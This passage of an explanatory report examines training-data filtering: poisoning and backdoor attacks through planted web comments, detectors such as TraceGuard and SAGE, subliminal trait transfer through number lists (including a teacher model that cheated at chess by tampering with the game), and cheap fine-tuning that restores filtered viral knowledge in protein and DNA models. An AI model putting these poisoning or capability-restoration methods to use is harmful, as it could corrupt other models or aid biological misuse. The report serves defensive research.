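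Their doubts are justified if the aim is to guarantee safety, but a filter with 99% recall still forces an attacker to plant a hundred times as many documents. A prankster who could write 250 documents in a few weeks probably couldn't place 25,000, especially if planted comments reach the corpus as rarely as Graf and colleagues estimate. But the Pravda network, at its 2024 rate, could produce 250,000 articles in a month. For the agent backdoor, the same filter would raise the requirement to 50 million documents, more than 2% of a monthly Common Crawl release. Filtering is most useful against attacks that already need a lot of data, and least useful against those that need little and have determined sponsors.

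The calculation also depends on *n* staying at 250 for models much larger than any yet tested. If it does, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant documents without increasing the number needed.

### Ten million false alarms

Poisoned documents are harder to find than to remove because they are so rare. Suppose an attacker plants 25,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion, about the size of Olmo 3's web pool after deduplication. A filter with 99% recall catches 24,750 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it flags about 10 million of those. Only about one in 400 flagged documents is then poisoned, a precision of roughly 0.25%.

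One person spending a minute on each flagged document would need about 80 years of full-time work to review them all. If nobody had planted anything, the filter would still flag 10 million documents, almost the same number. So even with a filter this accurate, a developer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether an attack had happened.

False alarms matter much less if the developer only wants to remove the poison. Deleting all 10 million documents would remove 0.1% of the corpus, and EleutherAI deleted more than 8% of its documents with little measurable loss. Banerjee and Aarne, however, warn that real filters remove enough harmless data to make models less capable, though their own calculation assumes no false positives. A 0.1% false positive rate may well be optimistic for a poison filter, and raising its recall from 99% to 99.9% would usually mean a stricter threshold and more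 false alarms.

### Misses are not random

The formula *n*/(1 − *r*) assumes that each poisoned document has the same, independent chance of getting through, which isn't true of real filters. A filter might catch every poisoned document written in 99 styles and miss every one written in a 100th style. Its recall would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each style. An attacker using the 100th style would need only 250 documents, rather than the 25,000 the formula predicts, because all of them would get through. Even 25 million documents in the other styles would all be caught.

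The first attacker may be even worse off than this suggests, because removing duplicates can reduce 250,000 copies of the same text to one before any safety filter runs. Once developers know what an attack looks like, they can also search for that exact pattern, with recall that may be close to 100%.

An attacker who wants to exploit a filter's blind spot has to find it first, which is easiest if the developer has published the filter. Banerjee and Aarne begin their report by imagining that Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, work out how its filters operate, and flood public code repositories with text the filters miss. Against an attacker like that, the difference between 99% and 99.9% recall on a standard test would matter very little.

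People who write ordinary harmful content aren't trying to get it into a training corpus. Football supporters abusing each other in a forum don't choose their words to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so a filter's recall on a representative sample of web pages is a reasonable guide to how much of their abuse it will miss. Filters still miss some kinds of harmful content more often than others. The method that Mendu and colleagues tested, for example, was worse at finding hate and violence than at finding toxic pages overall. A developer can measure and work on such a gap, because the supporters won't change how they write in response.

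## Whether a filter can recognise the data that does harm

Football abuse is easy to recognise. Planted data can be just as obvious, but it can also be a list of numbers in which no reader would find anything wrong.

### What an ordinary pipeline does to a planted comment

Most pipelines have no filter for poison, but their other steps might remove it by accident. Graf and colleagues got their estimate of 0.13% by measuring how often that happens, in an analysis called HALFLIFE. They took stored pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and replaced real comments with planted ones of about 38 words, such as a question and answer favouring Citroën over Renault. They ran the edited pages through the publicly released tools behind Olmo 3's corpus and posted nothing on live websites.

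The table shows how many pages or comments got through each step, as a share of those that reached it.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

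At that rate, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and 1 million, and think automated commenting could make that many.

The planted comments had little effect on which pages the last three filters removed. Together, these filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. They were rejecting pages for other reasons, such as being in the wrong language. A test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The team also had a language model reword its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had got through. This did not significantly improve survival, probably because whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it.

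The estimate of 190,000 is probably too low for a real attack. In a larger count of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were also much longer than a comment. But someone who chose pages carefully instead of at random might need fewer attempts.

Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work at all. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files and found no text adverts. Most slots were empty because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser and still found no advertiser's words in the text a crawler would collect.

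Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which turned out to protect fairly well against crude poison. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph, planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, and a trigger phrase attached to a harmful exchange survived in 6.7%. But the harmful content of those exchanges survived in 70%, and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. A model that rewrites text faithfully will keep a fluent false claim because the claim is part of the page's content.

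Later fine-tuning weakens the effect of some planted comments that a filter misses, most of all in larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, comments written as plain prose, which would be the hardest to filter, shifted the preference between companies by 18 percentage points before fine-tuning and had no measurable effect afterwards. Comments laid out like a chatbot conversation are much easier to filter, but they still had an effect of 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

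Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, since current filters score each page as a whole. Stripping comments would stop this attack without anyone having to recognise a poisoned comment, but it would also discard a lot of useful text, including any reader's correction to the blight post.

### Detectors built to find poison

A filter designed to find poisoned data should do better than one that removes it by accident. Two recent detectors were designed for images. An attacker can poison an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice, or by pairing it with a wrong but plausible caption.

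*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a few poisoned examples among many clean ones will change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. They must therefore have something in common, which an attacker can't easily avoid. Suppose someone wants an image model to mistake Renaults for Citroëns, and adds photographs of Renaults with captions that call them Citroëns. Each pair looks like an ordinary mistake on its own, but the most similar pictures in the corpus will mostly have captions about Renaults, which the planted captions won't match.

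TraceGuard looks for mismatches like this, counts repeated phrases, and checks whether deleting a phrase would make a caption fit its neighbours better. It ranks every example on six such measurements and treats those near the top of several rankings as suspicious. The developer doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned, because the method uses the rankings to determine how much to remove.

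Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attack and model. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack's success rate after training was 1% or less.

Losing 5.4% of the clean data may be acceptable, but it means that removal by TraceGuard is weak evidence of poisoning. If the same rates held in a corpus of 10 billion examples with 25,000 poisoned ones, the method would remove about 22,000 clean examples for every poisoned one. It also removes data from corpora that contain no poison, and it sometimes failed when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

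Other detectors compare new data with a reference set that the developer believes to be clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) say in *SAGE* that this is risky, citing tests in which Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that five such detectors failed badly even when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned pictures. With one detector, a single poisoned picture among 100 was enough to make it perform worse than random guessing. Checking the reference set by eye may not help. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures in which the attacker had altered the image but left its label correct.

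For web text, even finding a reference set is hard, because Common Crawl has no trusted copy.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own detector, needs only a few examples, but some of them have to be poisoned. The main test used a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The reference set had 20 clean pictures, two from each class, and two confirmed poisoned ones. A separate neural network, trained on different pictures, measured how similar each remaining picture was to these 22, and SAGE removed those that were more like the poisoned examples than the clean ones.

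Against three attacks that each tried to make a model misidentify one particular picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average. It removed at most 2% of the collection, although between a third and a half of what it removed was harmless. Two of the three attacks had succeeded at least 75% of the time without a defence, but none succeeded more than 5% of the time after SAGE removed the pictures.

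The filter worked less well against backdoors, cutting their success rates from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half the poisoned pictures, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE needs only two confirmed examples of poisoned pictures, but a developer can't have any before discovering an attack, so it seems better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to finding one. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned pictures less like each other. They haven't tested SAGE against such an attack, or on text.

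### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

TraceGuard and SAGE both depend on poisoned examples sharing a property that software can measure. For some text written by language models, nobody has yet found a reliable property to measure.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025, in which a model picks up another model's fondness for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the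 instruction about wolves, but in one version of the experiment it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 9% before the fine-tuning.

A mathematical result by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount Δ, including the change that makes it favour wolves. The teacher's outputs change by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is *η*‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative because *η* is positive and ‖*J*Δ‖² is a square.

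The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for that text. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step, close to the shared starting point. It doesn't show that a whole training run will pass on any particular trait.

The argument also depends on the two models starting out the same. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggested that developers only needed to avoid training on text from models closely related to their own.

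Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that training a model on data generated by a different model isn't entirely safe. They used small models with published training histories, which let them vary the starting parameters, the order of the pretraining data, the corpus, the size and the architecture. Preferences passed through number lists in every combination they tried, but usually much more weakly between different models.

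| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and a gain is an increase in the probability of naming the chosen animal. A few students gained far more than usual, up to 61 points even with different starting parameters and data order. But some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

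Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the standard instructions at the start of the conversation. Removing those instructions reduced the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 50% to 13%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in three models when all the parameters were trained, but Tang and colleagues got transfer that way in a small model.

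This disagreement matters for pretraining, which changes all of a model's parameters. All these experiments involved fine-tuning existing models, so they don't show that a few lists of numbers in a web corpus would give a new model any preference. The danger is clearer when developers deliberately train one model on another's output.

A developer can sometimes destroy a hidden signal without recognising it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier researchers did this by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. Tang and colleagues found that it doesn't always work. They replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher model had used each number to begin a reply. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models, and between 5% and 36% remained in another family.

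Another approach is to find the few tokens that carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on finding the places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. But finding them requires comparing teachers, which a developer can't do with only the text.

Number lists can pass on traits other than a taste for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when the request contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with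 11% for the original model.

In both cases, however, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, as well as from the tokens it wrote. Developers who train one model to imitate another can use these probabilities, but someone who plants text on the web can't supply them. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a harmless skill using only ordinary text. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

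A model may pick up a signal even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), a preliminary report, Long and Paulo trained a model on lists of random numbers. They changed which animal it named as its favourite by making it ignore certain numbers during training. They chose those numbers for that purpose, and an ordinary filter is unlikely to have the same effect by accident. Still, the experiment suggests that someone who controlled a filter could influence a model without adding anything to the corpus.

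### Small, harmless-looking datasets with broad effects

Data can also be readable and still teach a model something that nobody would expect from reading it. Nief and colleagues summarise two examples from Jan Betley and colleagues. In one, models fine-tuned to write insecure code behaved badly even on subjects unrelated to programming. In the other, models fine-tuned on old-fashioned bird names sometimes wrote as if it were an earlier century.

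A filter could catch the insecure code, since software can detect security flaws. The bird names are harder to catch because nothing is wrong with any of them. An old bird book is reasonable to include in a corpus, and in ordinary pretraining it would be a tiny part of a mixture with plenty of modern writing. The strange behaviour came from fine-tuning on little besides the bird names. To predict it, a filter would have to assess the dataset as a whole and infer what kind of writer would produce it.

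A filter can sometimes recognise the data that does harm. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a full description of two other harmless-looking datasets from the same line of research. The model then identified every problem example in both, with almost no false alarms. A developer would rarely have such a full description in advance.

Draganov and colleagues' own attack was harder to stop. It survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data, including some given full information about the attack, although one classifier blocked one of the four versions it was tested on. They demonstrated the attack only in fine-tuning, mostly with datasets that were entirely poisoned, and its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A web corpus would heavily dilute such data, so the result is more worrying for companies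 that fine-tune on outside datasets than for those that pretrain on the web. The researchers recommend auditing the finished model as well.

### What a content filter can be expected to catch

Content filters work best when the harm comes from what a document says. A guide to credit card fraud is harmful whoever wrote it and whichever model trains on it. The same is true of most abuse and much dual-use knowledge, even if people disagree about where to draw the line. Filters also work well on crudely poisoned data, such as gibberish after a trigger phrase, because the text looks odd by itself.

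Even a perfect classifier couldn't identify a fluent planted opinion from its text alone, because someone might sincerely prefer Citroëns to Renaults and say so in the same words as a paid propagandist. A developer would need information from outside the comment, such as how many similar comments appeared at the same time. TraceGuard is promising because it compares examples with each other, but its tests covered images paired with text, not ordinary web pages.

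Subliminal data is even harder to filter, because the same list of numbers can change one model's preferences and have no effect on another's, so no single label for the list could be right for both. The most practical precaution at present is probably to control where model-written text comes from. Microsoft AI has gone further by trying to keep such text out of its pretraining data, but this requires recognising the text first, and a short list of numbers contains very little evidence that a classifier could use.

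## Whether a filtered model stays ignorant

Someone can still teach a model the dual-use knowledge that a filter removed from its training data. EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing biology, but other researchers have since restored filtered models' missing knowledge for less than $80. They also found that filtering holds large models back more than small ones.

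### Filtering words instead of documents

EleutherAI's filter kept or discarded whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford argue that a document is too coarse a unit. If the post about tomato blight includes one sentence on treating a rash caused by the spray, a document filter must either keep that medical sentence or discard the whole post.

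Rathi and Radford trained their models on an educational subset of FineWeb and found that most of its documents mixed medical tokens with other text. Only about 23% contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

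The paper tests two ways of filtering individual tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the sentences readable but lets the model learn a little about the words from their surroundings. Removal prevents that by replacing each medical word with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

Either method needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They had language models describe the features of an open Google model and pick out the medical ones, 600 in all. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The label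 would then cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it to label the rest. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security.

The aim was to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, enough to learn some medicine but too few to show whether filtering removes dangerous abilities. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medicine, even though the document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own (0.94 versus 0.89 on a combined measure of precision and recall).

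### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical papers, a score for how badly it predicts the text. They then estimated how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens removed, an ordinary model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it would need about 1/30.

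The compute needed to train models like these grows roughly with the square of their size, because larger models also train on more text. By that rule, the model trained with tokens removed predicted medical papers about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest models in the main comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the measurements.

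The figure is also limited to how far behind the model is on release. It doesn't measure the effort an attacker would need to close that gap, and catching up can be much quicker than learning the subject from scratch.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models improved at medicine as size increased, but the ordinary models improved faster. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

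Loss can exaggerate the effect of masking, because masking means the model isn't trained to predict the same words that the loss is measured on. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models questions from medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to guessing on two of the three tests. When they asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model linked botulism to food.

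The filter was also about ten times less effective when the researchers applied it only to the last 60% of training. A developer who filters only the final, higher-quality stage of the data would therefore lose most of the benefit.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of documents in its prompt.

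### Relearning medicine, and refusing to discuss it

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict them as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with a common unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

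Document filtering, the method developers are most likely to use, therefore had only a small advantage over unlearning. EleutherAI had reported a more than tenfold advantage over the best safeguards added later. The models, subjects and tests all differed, so one result doesn't refute the other, but the tenfold figure clearly doesn't hold in every setting.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be harder to control when the subject comes up. Li and colleagues' work with 4chan posts suggested this, since models that had seen more abuse were easier to steer away from it. Rathi and Radford tested the idea by training their models to refuse consumers' health questions and answer everything else normally.

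The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers argue that a model can refuse medical questions just by noticing words it was never trained on, while recognising abuse is harder because the words are familiar and only their use is abusive. Another of their findings supports this explanation: small filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble using this method to make a model discuss one medical field and refuse another.

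### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes. To measure how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models using the altered labels. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Further errors did less and less harm because the filter had less effect left to lose.

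A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it remove far more text. The stricter filter catches nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on every other subject, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. However, the model will be somewhat worse at everything for the same amount of training.

The labels don't have to be very detailed. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse. A strong token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels could also become more accurate than the weaker one, but document classifiers did not. This could help with subjects where experts have time to mark suspicious pages but not individual words.

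### Restoring a protein model for less than $80

Developers filter training data for protein models as well as text models. Biologists use protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a language model learns from words. These models are usually open-weight and much smaller than the systems behind chatbots, so altering them takes little compute. Removing viral sequences from their training data has become the standard safeguard.

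Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with the same design as the widely used ESM-2 family. They compared models trained on nearly 50 million sequences with models trained on the same data without various sets of viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, about 0.1%.

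Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it had for text. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of how mutations affect a protein. Models trained without any viral proteins got 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of their improvement on viral ones.

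These averages combine very uneven results across viral families. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's drop in ability to fill in viral sequences. The unfiltered models had been best at that family, so they had more ability to lose through filtering.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The table shows how much computing it took for models trained with the broadest filter to match unfiltered models of the same size at filling in viral sequences. An exaFLOP here is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues gave the cost range in dollars for the largest model, and the other costs follow from their assumption that a high-end chip costs $4 an hour.

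| Parameters | Computing needed, exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The restored abilities seem real. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-parameter model predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins almost exactly as well as the unfiltered one.

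Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, a nearly fivefold increase in size, the cost rose three- to sixfold. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their largest would still cost only about $5,000 to $8,000. The cost could rise faster, as it did between the smaller sizes, but any extrapolation is uncertain with only five sizes and one training run for each.

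Maiwald and colleagues' result appears to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training data to recover. Part of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so a roughly constant amount of fine-tuning would be a shrinking share of it. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. But their larger models also needed more fine-tuning tokens in absolute terms, because they had further to catch up, even though they learned faster at each step.

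Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing EleutherAI's filter would cost less than $100. They interpreted the reported 17 hours on two chips as the total for four fine-tuning runs, which makes the cost of one run about $50. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $170. Anyone who could plausibly build a biological weapon could easily afford either amount.

The estimate has two weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues point out that it assumes the attacker already has suitable data. EleutherAI's filtered models were also still noticeably behind when the attack ended, so the $50 or $170 paid for only a partial recovery.

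### A partial recovery in a model of DNA

The best-known attempts to undo a filter on a model that people use involve Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms so that it wouldn't help anyone design human pathogens. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They withheld their code and some details of the method because of the risk of misuse.

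Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each step, so random guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning lowered the median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viruses kept out of the fine-tuning data. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. The first model reached 2.16 on the 110 viruses it had trained on, so much of what it learned was probably specific to those genomes.

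A second test measured how well models could identify mutations that help the Covid virus evade antibodies. A model that guesses would rank a mutation that does above one that doesn't half the time. The original Evo 2 did no better. The fine-tuned version was right 59% of the time, although it had not been trained on any Covid genomes. A specialised tool was right 80% of the time.

This recovery is real but weak. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process at once, which may have limited its performance. Maiwald and colleagues note that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back.

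Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that whether a filtered model stays ignorant after fine-tuning depends on how closely the missing viruses resemble the ones in the fine-tuning data. For close relatives, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip made the model predict as well as it did on the harmless DNA in its original training data. For more distant relatives, one longer attempt helped somewhat and another made no significant difference. They also found that the filtered model's internal activity contained some information about the effects of viral mutations even before fine-tuning, because the model had learned related patterns from other organisms.

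### How 300 million tokens and 100,000 can both be right

Glarou and Jaggi report the quickest recovery. They copied much of Rathi and Radford's set-up, including the choice of medicine as the subject to filter. Their document filter removed 20% of the corpus. At about a billion parameters, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words.

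Filtering individual tokens raised the requirement to 0.23 million tokens. The paper's own method, DETER, which also trains the model to be worse at medicine during pretraining, raised it to 2.09 million. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. With document filtering alone, the requirement stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens at every size.

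All of these amounts are tiny in absolute terms. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model this small would cost about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi's result is useful mainly as evidence that developers can make relearning much harder than filtering alone does. They don't claim to have built a barrier, and they say the attacks they ran defeated every method they tested.

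The studies measured recovery in different ways, which may explain why one filtered model stayed ignorant through 300 million tokens while another recovered the missing knowledge after a novel's worth of text.

| Study | Model | Missing subject | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Text, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Answering specialists' questions | Over 305 million (not fully recovered) |
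| Glarou and Jaggi | Text, about 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Filling in viral proteins | 790 million to 1.3 billion |

The choice of test probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which a novel's length of these papers would teach quite well. But to answer a specialist's question about viral vectors, the model needs particular facts, which must appear somewhere in the fine-tuning data.

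The filtered models also differed in how much they had to learn to match their unfiltered counterparts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on only about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for EleutherAI's, so it had learned little medicine and was easy to match. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi's filter was meant to keep, so their filtered model already had some relevant knowledge.

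Attackers' choices also affect the result. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that restored each model fastest, and EleutherAI warns that differences in data and settings make attacks hard to compare across papers. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning and that the advantage EleutherAI measured is not a fixed property of its models.

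The protein models needed more fine-tuning tokens than any others in the table, but restoring one still cost less than $80, so a token count doesn't measure cost either. Comparing safeguards requires running the same attack on the same models with the same test, as Glarou and Jaggi did for their four methods.

### Who is stopped when relearning is cheap

Filtering still works against someone who downloads a model and only asks it questions. It also kept working when EleutherAI fine-tuned text models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but fine-tuning on harmless pictures partly undid it in Friedrich and colleagues' image generators.

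Restoring the missing subject requires data, a suitable computer and the skill to run the training. Anyone can rent the computer. Skill used to be a more serious obstacle, but a small experiment in March 2026 suggests that it is shrinking. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the Evo 2 fine-tuning in a weekend with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The work cost about $760, and the agent never refused to help.

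The original work had taken Black, an expert, several weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had since published. The recovery was again partial. Perplexity on viruses outside the fine-tuning data fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant in such a small test. The experiment shows only that an agent can stand in for knowledge of biology, since an AI engineer is not a novice. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from this particular model is low, since other public models already do better at the same tasks.

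The remaining barrier is data, whose importance Righetti and colleagues illustrate with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. They estimate that training it cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today. The public database it was trained on took decades of laboratory work worth about $12 billion. If dangerous capabilities depend on data that is equally hard to produce, an attacker without it gains little from cheap computing or a capable agent.

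Data is harder to get in some fields than in others. EleutherAI estimates that collecting good documents on a dangerous subject for a text model could cost tens of thousands of dollars, far more than the computing. For protein and DNA models, most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate.

Righetti and colleagues therefore want identity checks for access to the most worrying new datasets and to powerful biological models. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling data. Their models became good at a viral family mainly by training on that family, and removing some families had little effect on the others. Withholding data on a newly studied family might therefore keep a model weak at it even if the attacker had everything else. But such controls can't recall data that is already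 public, including the viral sequences used to restore both the protein models and Evo 2.

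## What filtering removes that was worth keeping

Filters remove harmless text along with harmful text, much as controls on biological data would also slow down honest researchers. Because harmful pages are rare, even an accurate filter can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones. Some harmful pages may be useful too, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. A filter that removes a small share of a corpus may also remove a large share of the text by or about one group of people.

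### Whose writing the C4 blocklist removed

The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which a search engine had first used to filter its autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million documents. They sorted a sample of 100,000 of these by subject, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

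The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample the team checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including some about same-sex marriage.

The team also used a classifier trained on tweets to sort pages by dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

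These dialect labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to check samples. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had labelled as African American English with at least 90% confidence. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how much real African American English the blocklist removed, but the bias is probably real. A separate tool that detects grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he running" for "he is running", found every feature less often after the blocklist was applied than before.

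### What filtered text did to a model

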